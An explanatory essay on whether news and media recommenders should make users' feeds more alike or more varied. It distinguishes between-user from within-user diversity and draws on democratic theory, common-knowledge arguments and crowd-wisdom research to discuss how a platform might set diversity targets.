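# Synchronising or Diversifying Users' Perspectives: When a News or Media Recommender Should Reduce or Increase Filter Bubbles

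## What a filter bubble is, and the two kinds of diversity behind it

A filter bubble is a set of news, posts or search results that software selects for one person based on their past behaviour, and that differs from what other people see. The activist Eli Pariser popularised the term in 2011 as a warning. It applies to recommenders, software that selects and orders items (articles, videos, songs) for each user. News sites, social networks and music services all run recommenders, and whoever runs one decides, on purpose or by default, how similar users' feeds are.

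Newsrooms differ on whether readers' front pages should become more alike or less. Reuters Institute's *Personalised news* reports that Sky News UK does not personalise its homepage, while algorithms fill nearly all of the homepage of Canada's Globe and Mail, where editors keep the top three slots for the most important stories. Talking Biz News quotes a Wall Street Journal editor whose readers say they don't want personalisation, because they pay the paper to tell them what is important that day. In GXpress' *Filtered content for you… even if you’re in a minority*, a publisher defends personalising its front page, where the clicks of similar readers are the main influence on 97 of the 100 teasers. The publisher argues that this is fairer to people whose interests a majority-led ranking had ignored.

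These editors are deciding both how much a page resembles other people's pages and how varied it is in itself. Either can change without the other.

### How a recommender fills a page

*Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) describes a recommender's task as ranking candidate articles by how much they will interest the user. A content-based recommender does this by comparing each candidate with the user's reading history, so someone who has read six articles on interest rates gets another. Collaborative filtering can work without information about an article's content. It finds users whose past clicks resemble this user's and recommends what they opened. Most modern systems mix the two methods.

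Popularity is a simpler signal that requires no information about the individual reader. The software counts everybody's clicks and moves the most-clicked articles up. Nieman Lab describes a related technique, the bandit, an algorithm that tries articles out on readers and shows the most engaging ones more often. The simplest bandit gives all users the same engaging articles, while a "contextual" bandit adjusts the selection to each reader's history or location.

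A real front page usually combines several signals. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten does this. Editors place the first four articles by hand, plus three or four further down, and choose the pool from which an algorithm ranks most of the rest. Each article in the pool gets three scores from 0 to 100, for popularity, recency (which includes a news value set by the journalists) and recent click rate on the front page. The older, non-personalised system weighted these at 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 and gave every reader the same order. For a trial with subscribers, the newspaper added a personal score with a weight of 0.20, using collaborative filtering based on the previous 21 days of behaviour, and reduced the other weights to 0.40, 0.20 and 0.20.

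Suppose an article scores 80 for popularity, 60 for recency and 70 for click rate. Under the old weights, its total is 72.5 for every reader. Under the new weights, these shared signals contribute 58 points and the personal score adds up to 20 more. A reader whose personal score is 90 gets a total of 76, and a reader whose personal score is 10 gets 60, so the article may appear near the top of one page and well down the other. But because two readers' totals can't differ by more than 20 points at this weight, a story that scores very well on the shared signals stays fairly high for everyone. Whoever sets the weight therefore partly determines how much readers' pages differ.

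### Pariser's warning and Bruns's objection

Pariser's book opens in the spring of 2010, during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when he asked two friends to search for "BP". One got investment information and the other got news, although both were educated, left-leaning women from the American Northeast. He inferred that search engines and social networks were extrapolating from what each person had done, and from what similar people liked, until everyone had "a unique universe of information". In Outlook Business' *Cause for Concern*, an extract from the book, he describes three features he thought were new. People are alone in their bubbles, whereas even a golf channel has other viewers who share a frame of reference. They also cannot see the bubble, and they did not choose to enter it.

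He also complained, in an interview for The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), that the things people are likely to click on, such as sex and gossip, are not the things they need to know. This worry about the quality of what each person sees is independent of the worry about separate universes, since a whole country could click on the same gossip, and people in separate universes could each see rich and serious material.

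The media scholar Axel Bruns thinks the idea of the filter bubble has done more harm than good. In *Filter bubble*, Bruns (2019) objects that Pariser never clearly defined the term, so researchers have had to supply their own definitions, and a study that finds bubbles may not contradict one that finds none. He also thinks the evidence for bubbles is weak. In three studies from 2018, people with different political and other interests got largely overlapping results from Google's search and news services. Survey research by Fletcher and Nielsen found that people who come across news incidentally on social media use more online news sources than people who don't use social media.

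Bruns's objection about definitions is hard to answer. His evidence needs more careful reading because it covers two different things. The search studies compare one person's results with another's, while the survey counts how many sources a single person uses. Bruns also proposes a minimal definition, in which a filter bubble emerges when a group of people choose to communicate mainly with each other. This definition does not involve a recommender. His findings about search engines and friendship networks do not show whether a heavily personalised front page leaves two subscribers with anything in common.

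A later review supports him on the muddle. Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, began with 626 papers, narrowed them to 116 empirical studies that fitted their criteria, and coded 40 of those in detail, stopping when further papers produced no new categories. They found researchers using one label for three things:

- a lack of diversity in what the algorithm recommends, as in a comparison of the topics and politics of recommendations on two news websites;
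- a narrowing of what users click on or read;
- a reinforcement of what users prefer or believe in the first place.

Some studies look at more than one of these meanings. Because the reviewers chose papers to build categories, the review can't show how common each meaning is, but it helps explain why findings have conflicted.

### Two quantities, four kinds of feed

Pariser's two complaints concern different kinds of diversity, which *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) distinguishes. Between-user diversity ("inter-user diversity" in the paper) is how much one person's items differ from another's. Within-user diversity ("intra-user diversity") is how varied the items are that one person sees or reads. Each can be low or high, which gives four situations, illustrated below with two imaginary readers of the same news site.

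| | Each reader's feed is narrow | Each reader's feed is broad |
|---|---|---|
| **The two feeds are alike** | After a royal death, both readers get ten articles about the royal family. | Both get the same mix of war, budget, football and theatre, as they would from a printed paper. |
| **The two feeds differ** | One gets ten articles about football, the other ten about party politics. | One gets football, housing, medicine and opera; the other gets tennis, foreign affairs, schools and film. |

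Anwar and colleagues treat the filter bubble effect as a matter of degree and express it as between-user diversity divided by within-user diversity. The effect grows as the overlap shrinks between what people with different preferences consume. In the table, it is strongest for the football reader and the politics reader, and weakest for the two readers of the "printed paper" mix.

Homogenisation ordinarily means that different users' consumption becomes more alike. In that sense, it is equally complete in the royal and printed-paper examples, because the two readers in each get identical pages. Anwar and colleagues' formula for homogeneity gives different results for the two examples because it also depends on how narrow each person's reading is. Its value falls when each person's own reading widens, even if everyone is still reading the same things.

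We can infer little about one of the two quantities from evidence about the other. In 2021 the news organisation The Markup released a tool that compared the Facebook feeds of different groups of Americans. The Markup's *Popping the Filter Bubble* (2021) reports that Trump voters' feeds were then highlighting a speech by Trump and a post about "cancel culture", while Biden voters were getting articles about Biden and vaccine distribution. The difference between the groups is striking, but Pariser pointed out in the same piece that the tool filters for whatever differs most, so the cute animals that everybody likes may drop out. The comparison also doesn't show whether any one person's feed was narrow.

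The same gap makes "burst the bubble" an ambiguous instruction. Suppose an editor wants to do this for the football reader and the politics reader. The editor could replace both pages with the day's ten most-read articles, all about a murder trial. Both readers would then see the same articles, but each page would be as narrow as before. Or the editor could add science and theatre to the football page, and business and travel to the politics page. Each reader would then see a wider range of topics, but they would still have no articles in common. Either change can reduce the filter bubble effect as Anwar and colleagues define it, the first by lowering the top of the fraction and the second by raising the bottom.

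Readers' attitudes show some of the same split. Reuters Institute's *How audiences think about news personalisation in the AI era* (2025), based on a survey in 27 markets, found that close to half of respondents were comfortable with automated news selection. Some of those who were uncomfortable feared missing important stories and wanted a general overview, while some of those who were comfortable expected more variety, including articles they would not have found themselves. A single page could satisfy both groups if it carried the day's main stories for everyone and a wide range of other material. Anwar and colleagues say a news provider might want a similar combination, but insist that the right balance has to be judged case by case.

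### Alike in what?

Whether two feeds match depends on whether one compares their topics, events or viewpoints. Suppose a government announces a carbon tax, and one reader gets a column supporting it while another gets a column opposing it. The columns cover the same event, and so the same topic, but from opposed viewpoints. A third reader gets an article about melting glaciers, which shares the columns' topic of climate but does not concern the announcement.

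Vrijenhoek and colleagues measure events and viewpoints separately. They group articles about the same event or issue, whatever their angle, into story chains. Their Fragmentation score measures how little the story chains shown to different users overlap, while another measure, Representation, deals with viewpoints. The two column readers would count as fully overlapping on Fragmentation. An editor who wanted a shared public agenda might be content with that, but one who wanted each reader to meet both sides would have made no progress yet. To measure Fragmentation, language-processing software must first work out which articles belong to the same story, as Polimeno, Reuver and colleagues (2023) explain in *Improving and Evaluating the Detection of Fragmentation in News Recommendations*.

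Topics are easier to label than viewpoints, and they dominate research on diversity in news recommenders, according to *How public datasets constrain the development of diversity-aware news recommender systems* (2025). But variety of topic is a poor guide to variety of viewpoint. In *Towards Multi-Aspect Diversification of News Recommendations Using Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Reiter-Haas and Lex (2025) give an example with lists of four articles. Each article has a topic (climate or immigration) and a frame, which is its angle on the topic (health, culture, security or economy). A list's diversity is the average distance between pairs of its articles, with topic and frame counting equally.

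A list that covers both topics in a single frame scores 0.33, one that covers a single topic in all four frames scores 0.42, and one that varies both scores 0.75. A recommender that measured only topic diversity would rate the second list as having none. Framing isn't quite the same as viewpoint, since two writers can both frame immigration as an economic issue and still disagree about it, but the example shows that a list can be varied at one level and uniform at another.

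Sukiennik, Gao and Li (2024), as summarised in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025), found that the filter bubble becomes stronger as items are classified in more detail. This is probably because two people who both read "sport" look alike until sport is divided into football and skiing. A claim that feeds have become more or less alike therefore means little without knowing which categories the researcher used.

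### Exposure, consumption and belief

A recommender acts directly on exposure, which is what the system puts before a user. Consumption is what the user then opens, reads or plays. Aftenposten's logs record the two separately, with an impression when an article enters the visible part of the screen and a click when the reader taps on it. Holzleitner and colleagues report that readers with the non-personalised page clicked on about 52% of the articles they saw, a figure that excludes articles nobody clicked on. Because readers leave so much unopened, two people can be exposed to the same broad page but consume entirely different articles, one only the football and the other only the politics.

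Pariser has changed his mind about how exposure affects belief. His book assumed that a liberal who saw more articles from Fox News would grow more sympathetic to conservative views. In his 2021 conversation with The Markup, he called this "a bit of a naive or a simplistic view". He said the liberal often sees the most inflammatory item and thinks even less of Fox and its audience. Bruns, who is on the opposite side of the argument, reaches a similar conclusion. He cites research showing that readers of white supremacist sites are more likely than ordinary news users to visit the New York Times or similar outlets. He concludes that the filter that matters most is in people's heads, which would mean that people can read widely without changing their views.

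The word "perspective" tends to obscure the difference between what people consume and what they think. Anwar and colleagues write that a news provider may wish to synchronise users' perspectives, but the simulated users in their study have no opinions. Each has a fixed taste, represented by a number, and consumes items whose genres are also numbers. The simulation can show these users consuming more of the same things, but not whether they come to think alike.

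## Reasons to show people the same things, and reasons not to

The best-known argument for giving people some of the same news comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Democracy and the Internet* (2001), he imagined a system in which everyone designs their own supply of news and entertainment, so that one person gets only football and another hears only from conservatives. He thought a varied society would govern itself badly under such a system. He argued that people need to come across material they would not have chosen in advance, and that most citizens need a range of common experiences.

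Unchosen encounters raise within-user diversity, while common experiences lower between-user diversity. A city newspaper provided both, because someone who bought it for the sport also saw foreign news, and every reader saw the same headlines. A recommender can provide either without the other, so common experiences need to be justified separately.

### What shared experiences are good for

Sunstein offers three reasons for wanting people to have shared experiences. People enjoy some things more because others enjoy them too, as with the Super Bowl or a presidential debate. Shared experiences also give people who have little in common something to talk about. Finally, strangers who follow the same events may come to see one another as fellow citizens, which can have practical results. He points out that massive relief efforts are often possible only because millions of people learn of a disaster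 at once.

Sunstein and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit had already worked out the point about enjoyment in more detail in *Solidarity in Consumption* (2000). They call something a solidarity good if its value rises with the number of people enjoying it. By contrast, a morning coffee is worth the same however many others are drinking one, and a holiday resort may lose its value when everyone can go. People can enjoy a solidarity good separately, since someone watching a series alone may like knowing that others are watching it. This gives even a music service a reason to promote some of the same songs to everyone, though a fan who loves a band partly for its obscurity has the opposite interest. However, this is a weak civic argument. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit note that some solidarity goods are bad, and that people who enjoy one may pressure others to join in.

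The sociologist Elihu Katz was more worried about politics. In *And Deliver Us from Segmentation*, Katz (1996) argued that as channels multiplied, television had almost ceased to be a shared public space. Radio had fragmented in a similar way, but television had then replaced it as the place where a nation gathered. Katz saw no new medium that could replace television, and he feared for the cohesion of the nation-state. His example was Israel, and Galili (2016), in *Public Television*, introduces him as the founding director of Israeli television in the 1960s.

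Critics replied that common experience had not gone away. In *Shaking Hands*, a response to Sunstein, Schudson argued that much of it comes from everyday life rather than the media, and that this part may even be growing. Jacobs argued in *Different Media* that the big web portals gave people common experiences much as newspapers did. In March 2001, Yahoo, AOL and MSN each reached more than 45% of the internet audience.

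Jacobs's figure is a weaker reply now because it counts visits to a site, and two visitors to a personalised homepage can see almost nothing in common. Schudson's point is stronger, although people won't learn about a distant war or a pension reform from school runs and bad weather. Sunstein's evidence also has a gap. He calls the loss of shared experience a simple matter of numbers, since the lead story on one of three television networks reached far more people than any item can when there are thousands of sources. This supports a fall in common exposure but doesn't show that solidarity falls with it, a link for which he relies on examples.

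### Knowing that other people know

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe gives a more exact account of what a common source does. He studies coordination problems, in which each person wants to take part only if others do. In his example, two co-workers are separated by the crowd on a bus when a friend on the pavement shouts an invitation to a drink. Each wants to get off, but only if the other does. Both may hear the shout and still stay on, because neither can tell whether the other heard it. Even if the first sees the second look up, the second may not know that the first heard.

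They lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge. What's common knowledge?* (2015), Chwe applies the idea to a protest that millions of people would join as long as a million others did. Each person turns out or stays at home depending on what they expect the others to do. To get a crowd, an organiser has to change what people expect of each other, so it isn't enough for each person to hear about the protest privately.

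So a recommender would have to let readers know that others are seeing the same article, as well as show it to them. If a news app inserts an article into every feed without saying so, all its readers may learn about a flood warning, but each may suppose that the software picked the article for them. People who see a printed front page or an evening bulletin can assume that the rest of the audience sees it too. Chwe cites a web marketer who warned in 1995 that individually tailored newspapers would lose their power to establish what members of a community are all supposed to know. A plain label, such as "top story for all readers", would restore some of that power. Ranking by predicted engagement does not do this. *Finding Common Ground*, a 2026 study of the social network Bluesky, points out that such ranking is based on whether a viewer will interact with a post and ignores whether the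 viewer shares the background knowledge the post assumes.

Chwe looked for evidence in the price of television advertising. Viewers of a hit programme know that many others are watching, so companies whose customers care what other people buy should pay extra to advertise there. He examined 119 brands on three American networks in 1988 and 1989. The 18 brands he classed as "social", such as beer, pizza and computers, paid an average of $10.20 per thousand households, against $5.40 for products such as batteries and deodorant. They also advertised on more popular programmes, with an average audience of 7.1 million households against 5.6 million. Much of the price gap came from the kinds of people watching, but after he allowed for that, the social brands still paid $1.17 more per thousand, or roughly 20%. Chwe admits that the sample is poor and calls his classification fairly ad hoc. Thirteen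 of the 18 social brands are beers, so the premium may partly reflect something specific to selling beer.

A study in a Mexican village, described in Chwe's 2015 article, comes closer to isolating the mechanism. The political scientist Eric Arias tested an audio soap opera that condemned violence against women. People who heard it on a CD at home showed no significant change in attitude, but those who heard it over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting did. Terrain, rather than random assignment, determined who could hear the loudspeaker, so the two parts of the village may have differed in other ways. Still, the result fits Chwe's theory well, since the same programme changed attitudes only when people heard it publicly.

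His theory gives less support to the idea of a single feed for a whole country. *Community by Design* (2025) calls literal common knowledge an absurdly strict condition and works with approximations to it, which can arise within particular communities. Members of a trade union can coordinate a strike if they have all seen the call and know that they all have, even if nobody else has seen it. National common knowledge matters for tasks that a nation carries out together, such as an election or the response to an epidemic. Coordination also helps lynch mobs, so it is a benefit only when the thing people coordinate on is worth doing.

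### Letting people decide for themselves

One reason not to show everyone the same things is that people want different things. A trawler owner has good reason to read about fishing quotas every day, and an editor who replaces those articles with coverage of a royal wedding for the sake of national unity is putting their own judgement above the owner's. On this view, adults are entitled to decide what deserves their attention, so their feeds will differ.

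Sunstein accepts much of this. He calls the freedom to obtain whatever one wants "consumer sovereignty" and thinks it a worthy ideal for many purposes. But he doubts that freedom consists only in getting what one already prefers, because people can't find out whether a subject interests them if they never come across it. He does not propose to make everyone watch the same thing, and he prefers voluntary measures to regulation. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. The trawler owner can scroll past a shared headline at the top of a page in a moment. Losing the articles on quotas would be much worse for the owner, but Sunstein's argument doesn't require removing them.

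Some people value separation for its own sake. *Making Sense of Audience Change* (2026) collects the views of users of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform that had been gaining new kinds of users. Several thought its highly personalised feeds let groups with different interests live side by side with little contact, and one said that men and women often do not see each other there. Others were annoyed when World Cup posts or heated arguments kept appearing after they had tried to get rid of them. These are users' impressions, not measurements of their feeds, but they show that bringing two groups together also exposes them to quarrels, a cost that defenders of common exposure tend to leave out.

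Respect for autonomy, though, is a better reason to let people choose what they see than to let a recommender choose for them. What the trawler owner sees on social media depends largely on what similar users have engaged with, as *Recommended Selves* (2026) points out. A narrow feed deserves respect as someone's decision if they asked for it, but if software inferred it from a few weeks of clicks, they might reject it if they saw the alternatives. People can also freely choose to see what everyone else is seeing. Some of the respondents who told the Reuters Institute that they feared missing important stories wanted that.

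### Whose experiences are the shared ones?

Sunstein borrowed the phrase "the Daily Me" to describe a newspaper customised for one reader. In *Whose Republic?* (2002), the legal scholar Anupam Chander answered that for minorities, the traditional mass media were "the Daily Them", because they mostly showed the experiences of the majority, with an occasional and usually distorted portrait of everyone else. In *Republic.com*, Sunstein had said that Israel's old one-channel policy helped democracy by getting everyone to talk about the same issues, though he also found the policy troubling. Chander asks whether Muslim, Christian and other minority Israelis would agree that the channel had set an agenda they shared. The same question applies to the national gathering place whose loss Katz regretted.

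The philosopher Nancy Fraser had given the fullest version of this objection a decade earlier, in *Rethinking the Public Sphere* (1990). She was responding to Jürgen Habermas, who used "public sphere" for the arena, separate from the state and the market, in which citizens discuss their common affairs. Fraser kept the concept but rejected what she saw as his assumption that one public is better than many.

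Fraser argues that asking people to debate as if they were equals does not make them equal, and in practice helps those whose manner of speaking already commands respect. She cites research showing that in mixed-sex meetings, men interrupt women more often than the reverse and speak for longer. If such an unequal society has only one arena for debate, members of weaker groups have nowhere to discuss their needs among themselves, out of earshot of the people they may want to criticise, and are less able to say what is wrong when they join the general debate. So they do better when they also have what Fraser calls subaltern counterpublics, parallel arenas where they can develop their own account of their interests.

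Her main example is American feminism, with its journals, bookshops, conferences and festivals. Women in this counterpublic coined terms such as "sexual harassment" and "date rape" for experiences that the wider public had no good way to discuss. They also changed which issues the public considered its concern. Fraser writes that until quite recently, most people thought domestic violence was a private matter and affected only a small number of couples. Feminists developed among themselves the view that it was widespread and systemic, then argued for this view in public until domestic violence became a common concern.

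Fraser concedes that some counterpublics are anti-democratic. She wants them to stay engaged with the wider public, as places where members can withdraw and regroup but also learn to persuade everyone else. She argues that even an equal society would need several publics, because no single arena is neutral between cultural styles. It would also need at least one wider arena for policies that affect everybody. Sunstein starts from the opposite side but reaches a similar position. He approves of "enclaves" where people can develop views that others would silence, provided that members don't cut themselves off from opposing positions for long.

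Fraser's argument supports feeds that differ between groups, overlap within them, and give each group's concerns some way to reach the others, rather than feeds personalised for each reader. A counterpublic consists of people who read some of the same things and talk to one another about them, so its members need to have a good deal in common. A separate feed for each member could leave them as scattered as any other audience, and could also prevent them from reaching outsiders. If a recommender had shown articles about domestic violence only to people who had already clicked on such articles, it would have helped the feminists in Fraser's example to regroup but stopped them from persuading anyone else.

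Her example also shows why controlling a common feed gives so much power. Whoever fills the shared places decides which problems millions of people consider at the same time and which stay private. Chwe observes that censors usually crack down hardest on public communication. His theory explains why, since discontent threatens a ruler much less while each person thinks they are alone in it. A government or single company that chose everyone's headlines would be well placed to keep people thinking they are alone.

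A shared list based on readers' clicks can still leave out what a minority wants to read. Suppose a site has 1,000 readers, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority. Each majority reader opens five stories, and their clicks spread evenly over 20 stories, so each story gets 225 clicks. All 100 minority readers open the same story about their own community, which gets 100 clicks and ranks twenty-first, below 20 stories that each drew only a quarter of the majority. On any day with this pattern, a shared list of the ten most-read stories would leave out the minority's story.

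### When different mistakes cancel out

A shared source can also give everyone the same mistake. This worry has a precise form, which the social scientist Scott Page set out in his book *The Difference* (2007) and called the diversity prediction theorem. It concerns a group of people who each guess a number, and it compares the error of the group's average with the errors of its members:

*squared error of the group's average = average squared individual error − variance of the guesses*

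The variance is the average squared difference between each guess and the group's average. The proof starts by writing each person's error as the difference between their guess and the group's average plus the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring this sum and averaging over everyone gives the variance plus the group's squared error, because differences from an average sum to zero and so the cross-terms cancel. Subtracting the variance from both sides gives Page's formula.

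In the table below, the truth is 100 and two people guess.

| Guesses | Group's average | Average squared individual error | Variance | Group's squared error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80 and 120 | 100 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 90 and 90 | 90 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 80 and 140 | 110 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| 98 and 98 | 98 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Suppose two people guess 80 and 120 for a quantity whose true value is 100. Each is wrong by 20, but their average is exactly right. If both then read the same article and change their guesses to 90, each is wrong by only 10, but their average is now also wrong by 10. An editor who tested readers individually would count the article as a success, even though it made the group's average less accurate.

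The identity doesn't prove that diverse groups are wiser, though it is sometimes quoted as proof, because it holds for any set of numbers. The guesses of 80 and 140 vary more than 80 and 120 do, but the group's average is less accurate because the extra variety came from one person being further from the truth. Agreement also doesn't have to do harm. If an accurate report brings the people who guessed 80 and 140 to 98 each, the variety disappears and the group's squared error falls from 100 to 4. The formula gives a reason to worry about common exposure when the common source is biased or contains little information, and when people would otherwise have made different mistakes.

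In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested how people's guesses change when they see what others guessed. They put 144 students in Zurich into twelve groups of twelve and asked six questions about Swiss geography and crime. The students guessed five times on each question and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, they saw the average of the group's previous guesses on some questions, every member's guess on others, and nothing about the others' guesses on the rest.

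A few students guessed far too high when asked for Switzerland's population density, which was 184 people per square kilometre, so the ordinary average of the first guesses was 2,644. The geometric mean, which is less affected by very large numbers, was 132. The researchers therefore measured error and variety on the logarithms of the guesses, where Page's identity still holds.

Seeing other people's guesses made the students' own guesses converge but did not significantly reduce the groups' collective error. As the range of guesses narrowed, the truth tended to end up nearer its edge, so an outsider who consulted the group would have been more likely to look in the wrong place. The students also grew more confident, which is dangerous because they were treating agreement as evidence when they had received very little evidence.

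The individual students did gain some accuracy. By Page's identity, if the variance falls while the group's error stays the same, the average individual error must fall too. The psychologist Simon Farrell argued in a reply that social influence had made individuals more accurate. Whether the experiment counts against showing people the same things depends partly on whether one cares about what each citizen knows or about what they would decide together. It also matters that the students saw only one another's guesses, whereas a good news article brings in facts from outside the group.

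### Communities that share less

When people investigate something over years, rather than guessing a number once, their beliefs affect the evidence they go on to collect. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). His simulated scientists choose between two treatments. They know the success rate of the established treatment but not that of the new one, which is slightly better. In each round, every scientist uses the treatment they think is better, sees their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability.

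When all the scientists saw all the results, they agreed sooner but settled on the worse treatment more often than when they formed a ring and each saw only two neighbours' results. When everyone saw every result, an unlucky early run with the new treatment could put everybody off it at once, and then nobody produced the data that would have corrected them. In the ring, bad luck in one place took longer to discourage people elsewhere, so some of them went on testing the new treatment long enough to discover that it was better.

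Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor replied with *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They reran the model with different numbers of scientists, different amounts of data per round and larger differences in how well the treatments worked. Sparse connections helped only when the treatments were almost equally good and a small community was collecting little data. As the problem became easier, the benefit disappeared but the delay remained. They concluded that reducing communication is poor general advice.

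That reply seems right to me about how far the model can support a recommendation, and the model is even further from a news feed. Readers mostly don't run trials, so a reader who gives up on an idea rarely deprives anyone else of data. Zollman's result applies more naturally to newsrooms. If every reporter drops a line of inquiry because the first newspaper to try it found nothing, nobody will find the document that would have revived it. This is a reason to have several independent newsrooms, but it has little bearing on whether their readers should all see the results.

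### Sharing topics while varying viewpoints

An appealing compromise is to show everyone the same topics but a variety of views about them. *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?* (Bengani, Stray and Thorburn, 2023) quotes a statement in which the European Broadcasting Union asks for something like this, with media that give voice to competing views and also help to build a less fragmented society. Sunstein likewise wants citizens to encounter substantive questions along with a range of positions on them.

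The compromise settles part of the dispute. Neither Sunstein's argument nor Chwe's requires people to hold the same opinions. Two readers who have seen opposing columns about a new carbon tax can still argue about it at work and attend the same public meeting. The compromise is also consistent with Page's arithmetic, because errors can cancel only if people are answering the same question, and people who have read different things are more likely to make different errors.

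But "varied viewpoints" can mean giving each reader a different one of the two columns or giving both columns to both readers. The first policy keeps between-user diversity of viewpoint high and might keep the readers' errors independent, but it would do nothing for Sunstein's hope that people hear their convictions challenged. The second removes that diversity, because the two feeds would be identical on this subject. Anyone proposing the compromise has to say which policy they mean.

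Attention is also limited. If a reader looks at ten items a day, four shared topics with two viewpoints each would fill eight places, leaving two for fishing quotas, local news and everything else this particular reader cares about. Cutting the list to two shared topics frees four places but makes the choice of those topics far more important. The compromise hardly applies to a music service, because songs aren't rival views of one event.

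The hardest problem is who chooses the topics. Before feminists made domestic violence a public issue, an editor could have included every party's views on inflation, defence and crime and still left domestic violence out of the feed. Adding more viewpoints on the chosen topics would not have changed that. Even naming a topic can favour one side. An editor may file coverage of the same demonstration under "police conduct" or "public disorder", and the choice shapes what readers think the dispute is about, even if the articles under that heading are balanced.

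A recommender could partly remedy this by keeping a shared place for subjects that one group reads about heavily and others don't see. This would give a counterpublic the route to a wider audience that Fraser thinks it needs. Somebody would still have to decide which groups qualify, because a disability movement, an angling club and an extremist network can all produce the same pattern of clicks. Bengani and colleagues observe that the kind of media diversity people want often depends on how they think democracy should work. The media scholar Natali Helberger has developed this idea into separate targets for different models of democracy. An editor who fills the shared place is also applying a view of how democracy should work, even if it is unwritten.

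## Choosing a target from the platform's purpose

Anwar and colleagues recommend neither minimising nor maximising the filter bubble effect, because they think the balance should be judged case by case. The news provider in their example wants low between-user diversity, to keep its readers' perspectives synchronised, and high within-user diversity, so that each reader sees varied viewpoints.

A platform can't pursue both a common agenda and a wide range for each reader by setting a target for the filter bubble effect alone, because the effect is the ratio of between-user to within-user diversity, and very different feeds can produce the same value. Suppose that between-user diversity is 10 and within-user diversity is 40 on a regional news site, and that they are 15 and 60 on a national one. The effect is 0.25 on both, but the national site's readers differ more from one another and each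 of them reads more widely. An editor who cared most about a common agenda would prefer the regional site's figures, and one who cared most about each reader's range would prefer the national site's.

A provider that sets separate targets for the two quantities must still decide what its readers should share, which depends on what the service is for. Anwar and colleagues measure between-user diversity by comparing the average genre of what each person consumes, and two readers can have the same average without opening any of the same articles.

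### Four models of democracy

For news, *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (Helberger, 2019) gives the most developed answer. Helberger starts from the fact that democratic theorists disagree about what citizens need to know, and so would want different things from a news recommender. The article develops liberal, participatory and deliberative models, and briefly discusses a critical one. Vrijenhoek and colleagues, including Helberger, then worked out what each of the four models would mean for a recommender's scores.

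On the liberal model, a citizen's main political task is to vote. People may spend their time on cat videos and celebrity news, provided they know enough by election day and hear about emergencies in between. Helberger takes the second condition from Zaller, who compared the job of the press to that of a burglar alarm. A liberal recommender follows each reader's interests, so feeds can become very different. Helberger sees some good in this because liberal theorists give experts a large part in defining political issues, and someone who reads about little except water policy may be in an "expertise bubble" that makes them more useful to everyone else.

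Participatory theorists expect citizens to take part in politics between elections, so citizens need to have heard of the issues. Vrijenhoek and colleagues therefore want readers to see the same topics, though not necessarily the same articles. One reader might get a short explainer on a pension reform and another a long analysis. The selection should reflect the main opinions in society roughly in proportion to their support. Helberger adds that the software could nudge people who read mostly sport or celebrity news towards political news.

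The deliberative model assumes that people work out their opinions by arguing with others. A recommender built on it would concentrate on subjects of current public debate, give competing opinions equal space and favour a calm tone. It could still personalise. Helberger points out that software with data on a reader's opinions can select arguments the reader has not yet considered.

Critical theorists object, much as Fraser does, that a preference for calm, reasonable debate favours people who already hold power. In their model, a recommender gives marginalised groups extra prominence and includes anger, provocation and stories of everyday life.

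The table below gives the values that Vrijenhoek and colleagues expect under each model. A dash means that they set none.

| | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match to the reader's usual topics | Close | Loose | – | – |
| Match to the reader's preferred style and difficulty | Close | Close | – | – |
| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Emotional content | – | Medium | Low | High |
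| Balance of viewpoints | – | Mirrors society | Equal | Favours the under-represented |
| Presence of people from minorities | – | Medium | Medium | High |

Vrijenhoek and colleagues call for low Fragmentation under the critical model in their text but leave that entry blank in their table. The text makes better sense because, as Fraser points out, such groups also need to reach outsiders.

To illustrate the row on viewpoints, suppose that half of the available articles about a carbon tax support it, a third oppose it and a sixth call for rationing instead, and that a reader will see 12 of them. A participatory recommender would show six in favour, four against and two for rationing. A deliberative one would show four of each. A critical one would reverse the shares, perhaps showing two in favour, four against and six for rationing.

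Each of these rules has a weakness. Vrijenhoek and colleagues calculate the participatory shares from the articles available to the recommender, so if a newspaper's columnists nearly all support the tax, its recommendations could match its own output exactly and still misrepresent public opinion. They acknowledge that a recommender can't make up for a narrow pool of articles. Equal shares depend on how the opinions are divided. If an editor splits the tax's opponents into those who think it too high and those who think it too low, there are four camps with three articles each, and the opponents' share rises from four articles to six. Splitting opinions can also skew the critical rule, which can give a lot of space to an opinion that is rare because the evidence is against it.

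### From a purpose to numbers

The table gives directions but no amounts. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) uses scores of this kind and notes that neither end of the scale, 0 or 1, is good or bad in itself, so an engineer has to choose a target value. *D-RDW* (2025) compares news recommendation algorithms and ranks the results by how close they are to target values derived from a chosen mix of content. For some familiar diversity measures, these targets were not at the usual ends of the scale.

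Vrijenhoek and colleagues advise a media company to choose a model of democracy in discussion with its editors, look up the expected values, and then decide how much weight each should have against matching readers' interests. This is sound advice, but it doesn't tell anyone how many stories readers should have in common. A more specific procedure has four steps:

1. Name the purpose precisely enough to rule something out. "Informing the public" is compatible with almost any feed, but "making sure every adult in the region knows what the next election is about" rules out one that never mentions the election.
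2. Choose the level at which users should overlap: event, topic or viewpoint.
3. Set a floor for the number of shared items and another for the variety within each user's feed.
4. Set the period over which to measure each floor.

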